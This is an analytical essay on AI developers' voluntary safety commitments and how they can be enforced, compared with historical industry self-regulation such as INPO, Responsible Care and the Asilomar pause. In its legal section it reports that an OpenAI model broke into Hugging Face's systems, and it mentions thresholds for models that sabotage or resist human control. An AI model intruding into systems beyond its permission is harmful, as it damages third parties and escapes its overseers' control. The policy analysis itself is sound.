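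Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate the programme's effect by using pressure on a company's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, and its plant in Louisiana joins too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly change pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme. This approach assumes that Dow does not carry cleaner methods from one plant to the other, which they tested indirectly.

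They found no reduction either. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised air pollution per employee, weighted by danger, by 7 to 9 per cent, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. In the simple averages, however, this pollution fell by 11.8 per cent a year for members and 2.6 per cent for the rest, so the finding depends heavily on how well the statistical comparison works. Still, two studies using different methods both failed to find the promised benefit.

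One reason may be that the chemical companies were protecting their shared reputation, whereas fishermen who agree to limit their catch suffer directly if the fish disappear. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think without changing what factories emit. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

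Both studies cover the programme's early form. When the Duke Chronicle reported on the research (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. The studies therefore don't show whether the stricter version did better.

### Nuclear utilities that inspected each other

The nuclear industry's equivalent of Bhopal, though without the deaths, was the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards alongside stricter federal ones. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the companies' shared risk, since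 an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin them all.

Much of the detail about INPO comes from *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The commission was considering whether the oil industry should copy INPO, which at that time covered 66 sites and 26 utilities. Every two years, a team of about twenty people spent two weeks inspecting each site. Some were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from other utilities.

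The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each nuclear site from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year its president read out all the grades to the utilities' 26 chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5, which INPO last gave in the late 1980s, meant a shutdown. The utilities' jointly owned insurer could also see the grades, and it charged more for badly run sites. If a utility had left INPO, the insurer would probably have discussed whether to cover it at all.

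INPO took time to build this authority. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged it during INPO's first five years, after which a review by senior executives made it stronger. Its main test came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy them, and in 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut. A panel convened by INPO then attacked the company's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

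INPO had been complaining about Peach Bottom for more than two years before a public body closed the plant, though the oil spill commission treats the case as proof of INPO's power. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Government regulation had also reduced competition among the utilities, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that did not. INPO is therefore evidence that peers can supplement an enforcer, but not that they can replace one.

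It is also unclear how much they added. Emergency reactor shutdowns became rarer, and the oil spill commission reports a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s. But the federal regulator also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and every utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite this problem as a general reason why the effects of programmes that a whole industry adopts at once are hard to measure. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has accused INPO of not being rigorous enough at some plants and questioned whether a body paid by the industry can judge it impartially. Peach Bottom was in trouble again in 2007 because guards had been sleeping on duty.

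### Biologists who waited

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could discuss the risks. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind would give bacteria a resistance that their species did not already have, and the other would attach genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy.

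Nobody had the job of checking whether scientists observed the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that it was "universally observed", although many scientists disliked it, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same words. Cook-Deegan (1997), in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, says only that no violations are known, which is as far as the evidence goes without inspectors. A secret breach would have been of limited use to a biologist, however, because scientists earn credit by publishing, and a paper on a forbidden experiment would have exposed its author.

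The pause lasted only seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with a scale of precautions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out four levels, from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench up to air locks and compulsory showers. It also includes a request that scientists keep deferring the most dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, adopted a draft of the statement as interim rules on the day the meeting ended.

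Cook-Deegan knows of two breaches of the federal rules that followed. Early in 1977 a researcher in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that an official committee had approved but the agency's director had not yet certified. The breach began as a misunderstanding, and the researcher destroyed the bacteria, started again with a certified plasmid and faced no further action. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, knowingly put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

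So the rules with penalties have more known breaches than the promise without any. That doesn't make the promise stronger, because the rules ran for years, applied to many more experiments and left records that reporters and investigators could follow. The temptation to break them had also grown, since by 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone insulin. During the pause, no comparable result was within reach, everyone lost the same few months, and the meeting was approaching. Most of those who waited also wanted to keep outsiders from writing the rules for them. Berg doubts that the same approach would work where economic interests are at stake or people disagree about basic values.

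### Why people remember these cases

These promises are not a random sample. People still discuss Asilomar because it worked, and Berg notes that each new controversy in biology brings calls for another one. INPO became a model for the oil industry because of its reputation. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because American law made factories report their emissions, and King and Lenox say that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Historians remember Argentina's seventeen months of convertibility because of how they ended.

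Suppose half of all such promises hold, and people remember one in five of those but only one in twenty of those that quietly lapse. Four out of five remembered promises will then be successes. The bias can reverse when failure means disaster. The oil spill commission's warnings included a voluntary scheme under which investment banks assessed their own risks until 2008, and a voluntary plan for storing coal ash that came before a spill of more than a billion gallons in Tennessee. The commission would not have included equally weak plans that had better luck.

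Some industries are also more likely than others to make such promises. Nash finds that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries that the public already distrusts or thinks dangerous. These industries are probably under threat of regulation when they make their promises, so even a voluntary code may get some of its force from the state.

### What the lasting promises shared

The clearest contrast is between INPO and Responsible Care. Both followed a disaster, and in both the companies shared a reputation, but INPO inspected its members while the chemical association accepted each company's word. Clearing houses also audited their members, and biologists could at least read each other's papers. King and Lenox draw a similar conclusion from the comparison and suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders.

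A party that broke its promise would also lose something it needed soon, such as access to clearing or affordable insurance. The chemical companies risked losing only their association membership, which no company had ever lost. Help for struggling members seems less decisive on its own, because the chemical association offered it too.

Monitoring was probably easier among 26 utilities than among well over a hundred chemical companies. But being few in number was not enough to keep Argentina's five banks to their promise. The pause in biology had the weakest means of enforcement, but it also required the least of its participants.

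It is impossible to say which of these features mattered most, because they tend to occur together and there are only five cases for five or six possible causes. INPO had inspections, penalties, few members, little competition and a federal regulator, while early Responsible Care had almost none of these.

The five cases are even weaker evidence of how often promises hold. Counting Britain, INPO and the biologists as successes gives three out of five. If the five were a random sample, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. Only Responsible Care and the biologists' pause relied on promises that no public body was enforcing at the time. Of those two, only the pause held, and the interval for one success out of two runs from 1 to 99 per cent.

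## What have AI developers promised, and who could enforce it?

AI developers have made three kinds of safety promise, and one document often contains more than one kind. First, most large developers publish their own policies. Second, groups of developers have made matching promises to a government, with each company responsible only for its own. Third, some promises depend on what rivals do. These are closest to the position of the Argentine banks, because one bank's refusal to pay gold could make it harder for the others to keep paying. None of these promises gives a developer a claim against another that breaks its word, and the five banks had no such claim on each other either.

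### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), include testing by insiders and outsiders who try to make a model misbehave, protection of unreleased models against theft, public reports on major new models, and ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market.

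The introduction to the text mentions a duty to make products safe before release, but none of the eight commitments sets a safety threshold, so a company could test a model, find it dangerous, publish that result and release the model anyway without breaching any commitment. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House wrote that managing the risks would require new laws and enforcement.

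The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among the signatories. Each company promised to publish how it would measure the risks of its frontier (most capable) models, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not sufficiently reduce. But each could decide for itself how much risk was too much. The Argentine Congress had similarly fixed the peg but let each bank choose its own reserve ratio.

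### What the companies' own policies contain

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four safety thresholds. A model reaches the lowest if it could significantly help people with a basic science degree make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. A higher one covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to invent new weapons of this kind. Another covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

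The last threshold is automated research. Anthropic would treat it as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible reason.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Once research is automated, it thinks a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that point is a set of projects, including experimental security research and a system that logs all critical development work and searches the logs for problems. It hopes to meet the industry recommendations too, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It also publishes a safety roadmap, whose contents it describes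 as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other companies already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

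Outside reviewers can criticise Anthropic's risk reports, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for their agreement. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge it. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers, who may publish anything, including complaints about Anthropic, except confidential details.

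OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company still described it as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds in each area, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

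The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work and had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. That response became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI reached that conclusion itself, from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

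At OpenAI, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might resist human control.

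| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version described | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate, on staff advice | Internal review bodies |
| Who may amend the policy | Board, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or delegate; board may reverse | The company |
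| Effect of rivals' conduct | Some promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Adoption of safeguards may depend on what others adopt (text of February 2025) |

At all three companies, the people who would lose most from a delay also decide whether a threshold has been reached. The Argentine directors had similar discretion over lending and reserves, but they could not decide what counted as payment. The AI thresholds mostly depend on whether an argument is convincing, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

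### If a rival goes ahead

OpenAI has the clearest competitor clause, a term that lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. The clause drew particular attention, according to the report *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Before using the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

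These are real limits. But suppose we scored safeguards out of ten, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless newcomer at 2. OpenAI could then drop to 3, provided it judged that the world was no worse off. Another company with the same clause could follow, and the least careful developer would influence the safeguards of all the others. The clause also does poorly by Bordo and Schwartz's standard for escape clauses, since outsiders can see a rival's release but not how well its safeguards work. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves.

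Anthropic's version works differently. An appendix to its policy sets out what it will do in three competitive situations involving highly capable models, defined as those past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it at least matches them. If only one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard, and Anthropic could bear the same burden, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

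These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic would then have no lead to give up, and it could not show that all its competitors were being careful. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, and Anthropic (2026) explains in its version log that it remains free to do so, but it does not promise to. A delay would probably also be most damaging in such a race. If the Province's bank did stop paying gold in June 1884, the Banco Nacional was in roughly this position for the rest of the year.

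Anthropic says it has not promised more because, if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. This is a serious argument, though every developer can make it about the others. Google DeepMind made a similar point in February 2025, when it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

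### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 voluntary commitments, did not sign. The accord's name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

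*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. A company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and that keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from those responsible for the other three layers and make sure problems are fixed.

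The six companies already followed several of these practices, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The accord mainly adds that someone other than the people building the models should check them. The nuclear utilities had such checks, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care program lacked them in its early years, so the accord starts from a better design than that program did.

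But the accord contains no safety threshold. If an auditor reported that a company's controls had failed, the company would be expected to repair them but would have no duty to hold back the model in the meantime. The four layers also don't specify how good the controls must be or what makes an auditor independent. The public would learn of a bad audit only if the company or the auditor chose to publish it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

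Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The phrase therefore seems to mean that a company that broke its promise would deserve blame. Blame can matter to a company that needs customers, staff and political favour, but the person best placed to assign it here is a president who opposes new AI rules. The accord's text does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

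The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies accepted those listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors will apply, and they will write those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary.

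A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees all this. Its leaders warned in October that late reporting of incidents and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. One vice chair is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and hacks.

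Separately, an executive order of June 2026 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving the government access to models up to thirty days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Both schemes would help officials notice a problem, but officials would still need some legal power to act on it.

### A body of their own, and a common limit

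Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body for AI safety that would operate without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The obvious model is INPO, the nuclear utilities' institute, but an insurer and a federal regulator backed INPO. An AI standards body would need a substitute for them, perhaps large customers or cloud providers that refuse to deal with any developer that fails its inspections. It would also need to bring in developers other than the founders, since a careless outsider could trigger the members' competitor clauses.

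On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Unlike the accord, it would set a shared safety threshold: developers would agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

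A common limit needs a measure that every company can apply, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing blindly among ten words. Better prediction lowers the score, so the limit would be a score that no developer could go below without better safeguards.

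Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. This training can make a model far better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer's models could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

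The disagreement is about the unit of account. Argentina settled on one in 1881, when Congress defined the peso as a weight of gold, and this was the easy part of its reform. AI developers haven't yet settled on a unit. At the beginning of December 2026, OpenAI's limits were still a proposal and had received one reply, which was sympathetic but sceptical.

### What existing law can reach

Parts of what developers have promised are enforceable under at least four bodies of law, the strongest of which is European.

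| Law | Who enforces it | What it reaches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Assessing and reducing severe risks from the most powerful models on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Publishing and following a safety framework; reporting serious incidents; false statements about risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
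| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | Duties similar to California's | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers | Usually an order first, and fines for breaking it |

Under the EU AI Act, providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the Commission has had power to enforce these duties. It can order a company to take a model off the European market or fine it up to three per cent of turnover, which even a large company would notice. But the duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market. They may not cover a model that a developer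 in California uses only for its own research, and automated research would begin with such models.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most directly to the companies' own policies. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. The developer may still change the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within thirty days. A $1 million fine is also small for a company like OpenAI, which Basu reports was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It would be like fining someone with $1.4 million one dollar.

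The companies can also decide which promises to put in the legal document. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and it says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. An attorney general might argue that the voluntary policy counts as part of the framework. If that argument failed, the attorney general could use the law to enforce only the modest promises, because the more ambitious ones would fall outside the legal document.

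Congress could also override state AI laws, and Duball notes that it has already tried. If it succeeded, developers would be excused from a legal duty by a higher authority, much as the Argentine banks were by the decrees of January 1885.

The FTC can act against a company that makes claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It would have an easy case against a developer that advertised safety tests it had not carried out. The case would be harder if a developer openly weakened its policy and then followed the new one, because it would have broken a promise without deceiving anyone about what it was doing. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The FTC's chairman is also one of the heads of the federal task force, according to Ruberry (2026),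 in *Trump unveils AI task force*, so the same official is involved in both seeking the companies' cooperation and investigating two of them.

Private lawsuits add some pressure, but they mostly concern harm rather than broken promises. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claim relies on a Californian law against computer intrusion, so it would be available even if OpenAI had never promised anything. Investors may matter more once developers sell shares to the public, since they can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told.

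These measures still leave out several of the most important promises. None of the laws sets a level of capability at which a developer must stop training. None requires Anthropic to keep its promise to delay when it is ahead if its board amends the policy first, and none requires OpenAI to stay safer than a careless rival. The White House accord creates no legal duty to follow its recommendations, and the planned standards body and proposed capability limits do not yet bind anyone. Existing law can punish a developer for lying about a safeguard, and in Europe it can require safeguards, but it can do much less about a developer that publicly decides to abandon a promise.

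### When keeping the promise could be illegal

Competition law may also treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn the plainest kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. Companies that agreed to hold back better products would come close to limiting output. If they were sued and lost, they would owe three times the damage they had caused. A developer could therefore, in principle, be penalized for keeping a joint promise to pause but not for breaking it.

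Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 a society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned price competition among its members because such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it rested on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable. Encouragement from officials is not a reliable defence either. In 1940 oil companies argued that the government had known and approved of their scheme to support prices. The Court rejected that defence because no statute had authorised the scheme, and it upheld their convictions. A "morally binding" accord would probably give no more protection than official approval did.

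The risk under competition law depends on what the companies agree to do. Using common test methods and sharing information about attacks are much less risky, since courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared the company's joint safety work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. Lehane thought that collective safety mattered more than first obtaining an exemption from competition law. The comparison fits sharing accident reports better than it fits a pause, because aircraft makers don't agree to delay their next models.

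A company acting alone faces less antitrust risk. It can slow down whenever it likes, and can even say that it would do so if others did, though the FTC has treated some such public offers as invitations to collude. Anthropic's appendix is probably safe, because it describes how Anthropic will respond to what it observes and asks nobody to agree. Anthropic's caution about relying on rivals may therefore partly reflect antitrust law as well as competition between developers.

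Congress has considered a narrow exemption. Kitson describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, reportedly included in a defence act, that would let companies share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The bill would not cover an agreement to delay a model. European law is a little more flexible because it exempts agreements whose benefits to consumers outweigh the loss of competition. In 1999 the European Commission used that exemption to let manufacturers agree to stop making their least efficient washing machines.

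The Defense Production Act of 1950 already offers one route to a pause under American law. The president can authorise companies to make a voluntary agreement for national defence, provided the attorney general finds that no less restrictive agreement would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the terms can use the agreement as a defence against competition lawsuits. Developers could then limit capabilities together without fearing a cartel case, but only while the government supported the agreement.

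## How have AI developers' promises held under pressure?

Existing law can do little about a developer that openly drops a promise, so a lot depends on what developers do when a promise becomes hard to keep. Up to December 2026, they had mostly kept the easy ones and had rewritten several of the harder ones before they were tested. The main exception came in August 2026, when OpenAI held back work on a model partly because of its own safety threshold. No developer is known to have stopped because of a threshold shared with its rivals, who have not yet agreed on one.

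### What the signatories of 2023 can show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check on the 2023 White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws in its systems, and asked them about each of 16 companies. Seven of the companies had signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. A company earned a point on a question only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

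The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for leading developers. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for those that signed in September. The July signers were the six Forum members and Inflection, which scored 37, so it is hard to say whether membership, early signing or size matters most.

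Results also varied widely by commitment. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them made no such models and received full marks by default. The eight that did averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

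Developers did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each got at most two of the three available points, and the average therefore could not exceed 21 per cent.

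All these scores measure disclosure. A company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it would score zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible. So the eleven may have broken their promise, or may only have failed to disclose what they did. A point doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The commitments were also so vague that the two researchers who each scored every answer disagreed at first on 117 of the 480.

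It is also unclear how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. AI developers have no public register like the one that let King and Lenox test Responsible Care, and Wang and colleagues had no measure of what the companies would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on each commitment six months after making it.

The easiest part of the 2024 Seoul commitments to check is whether each company has published a safety framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count twelve companies that had one by early 2026. Sixteen companies had signed at the time of the summit, so at least four seem to have missed even this step, unless the count is incomplete.

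In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including court rules on sentencing software and the regulation of medical devices, and rates the design of the voluntary commitments as the weakest. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost admits that six cases are too few to separate the effects of weak design from those of very capable AI.

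### Three things that can happen to a promise

A breach is conduct that a promise forbade at the time. An amendment changes the promise first, so the same conduct no longer breaks it. A promise is untested if its condition has not yet come true, and we learn very little from the fact that a developer hasn't broken it.

Argentina's banks breached their promise when they refused to pay gold in December 1884. Two years later, the government amended the promise by postponing the return to gold a few weeks before it was due. Noteholders received no gold in either case.

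Clear breaches of a safety threshold by AI developers are hard to find in the public record, but amendments to their rules are common. A developer that changes a rule years before it applies may simply have learned something. If it makes the change in the month the rule starts to apply, avoiding the rule is a more obvious motive.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It defined sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrow its ability to protect them.

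Anthropic's policy always allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 text permitted this only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, set a much lower bar, requiring only that another developer be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

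Other changes were smaller. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the October 2024 version also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it was building models at the level below.

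The amendment of 14 May 2025 is more awkward because Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just as the standard began to apply. The amendment removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on theft, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into use that same month. It argued, reasonably, that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Anthropic was also the only company of the 16 for which Wang and colleagues had found evidence of a programme against insider threats.

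The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's new policy dropped its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now promises, whatever its rivals do, to maintain its ASL-3 protections and to publish regular risk reports and its safety roadmap. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also gave up a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

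Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous. By the time a longer laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available. Federal politicians had shown little interest in safety rules, and the research institute RAND said the highest security standard was not currently possible. An executive told TIME more bluntly, in a remark that Semafor repeats, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

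Williams and Freund describe another problem. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. The same incentive exists under every policy that lets a developer judge itself, including those of Anthropic's rivals, and it remains even though one company has admitted to it.

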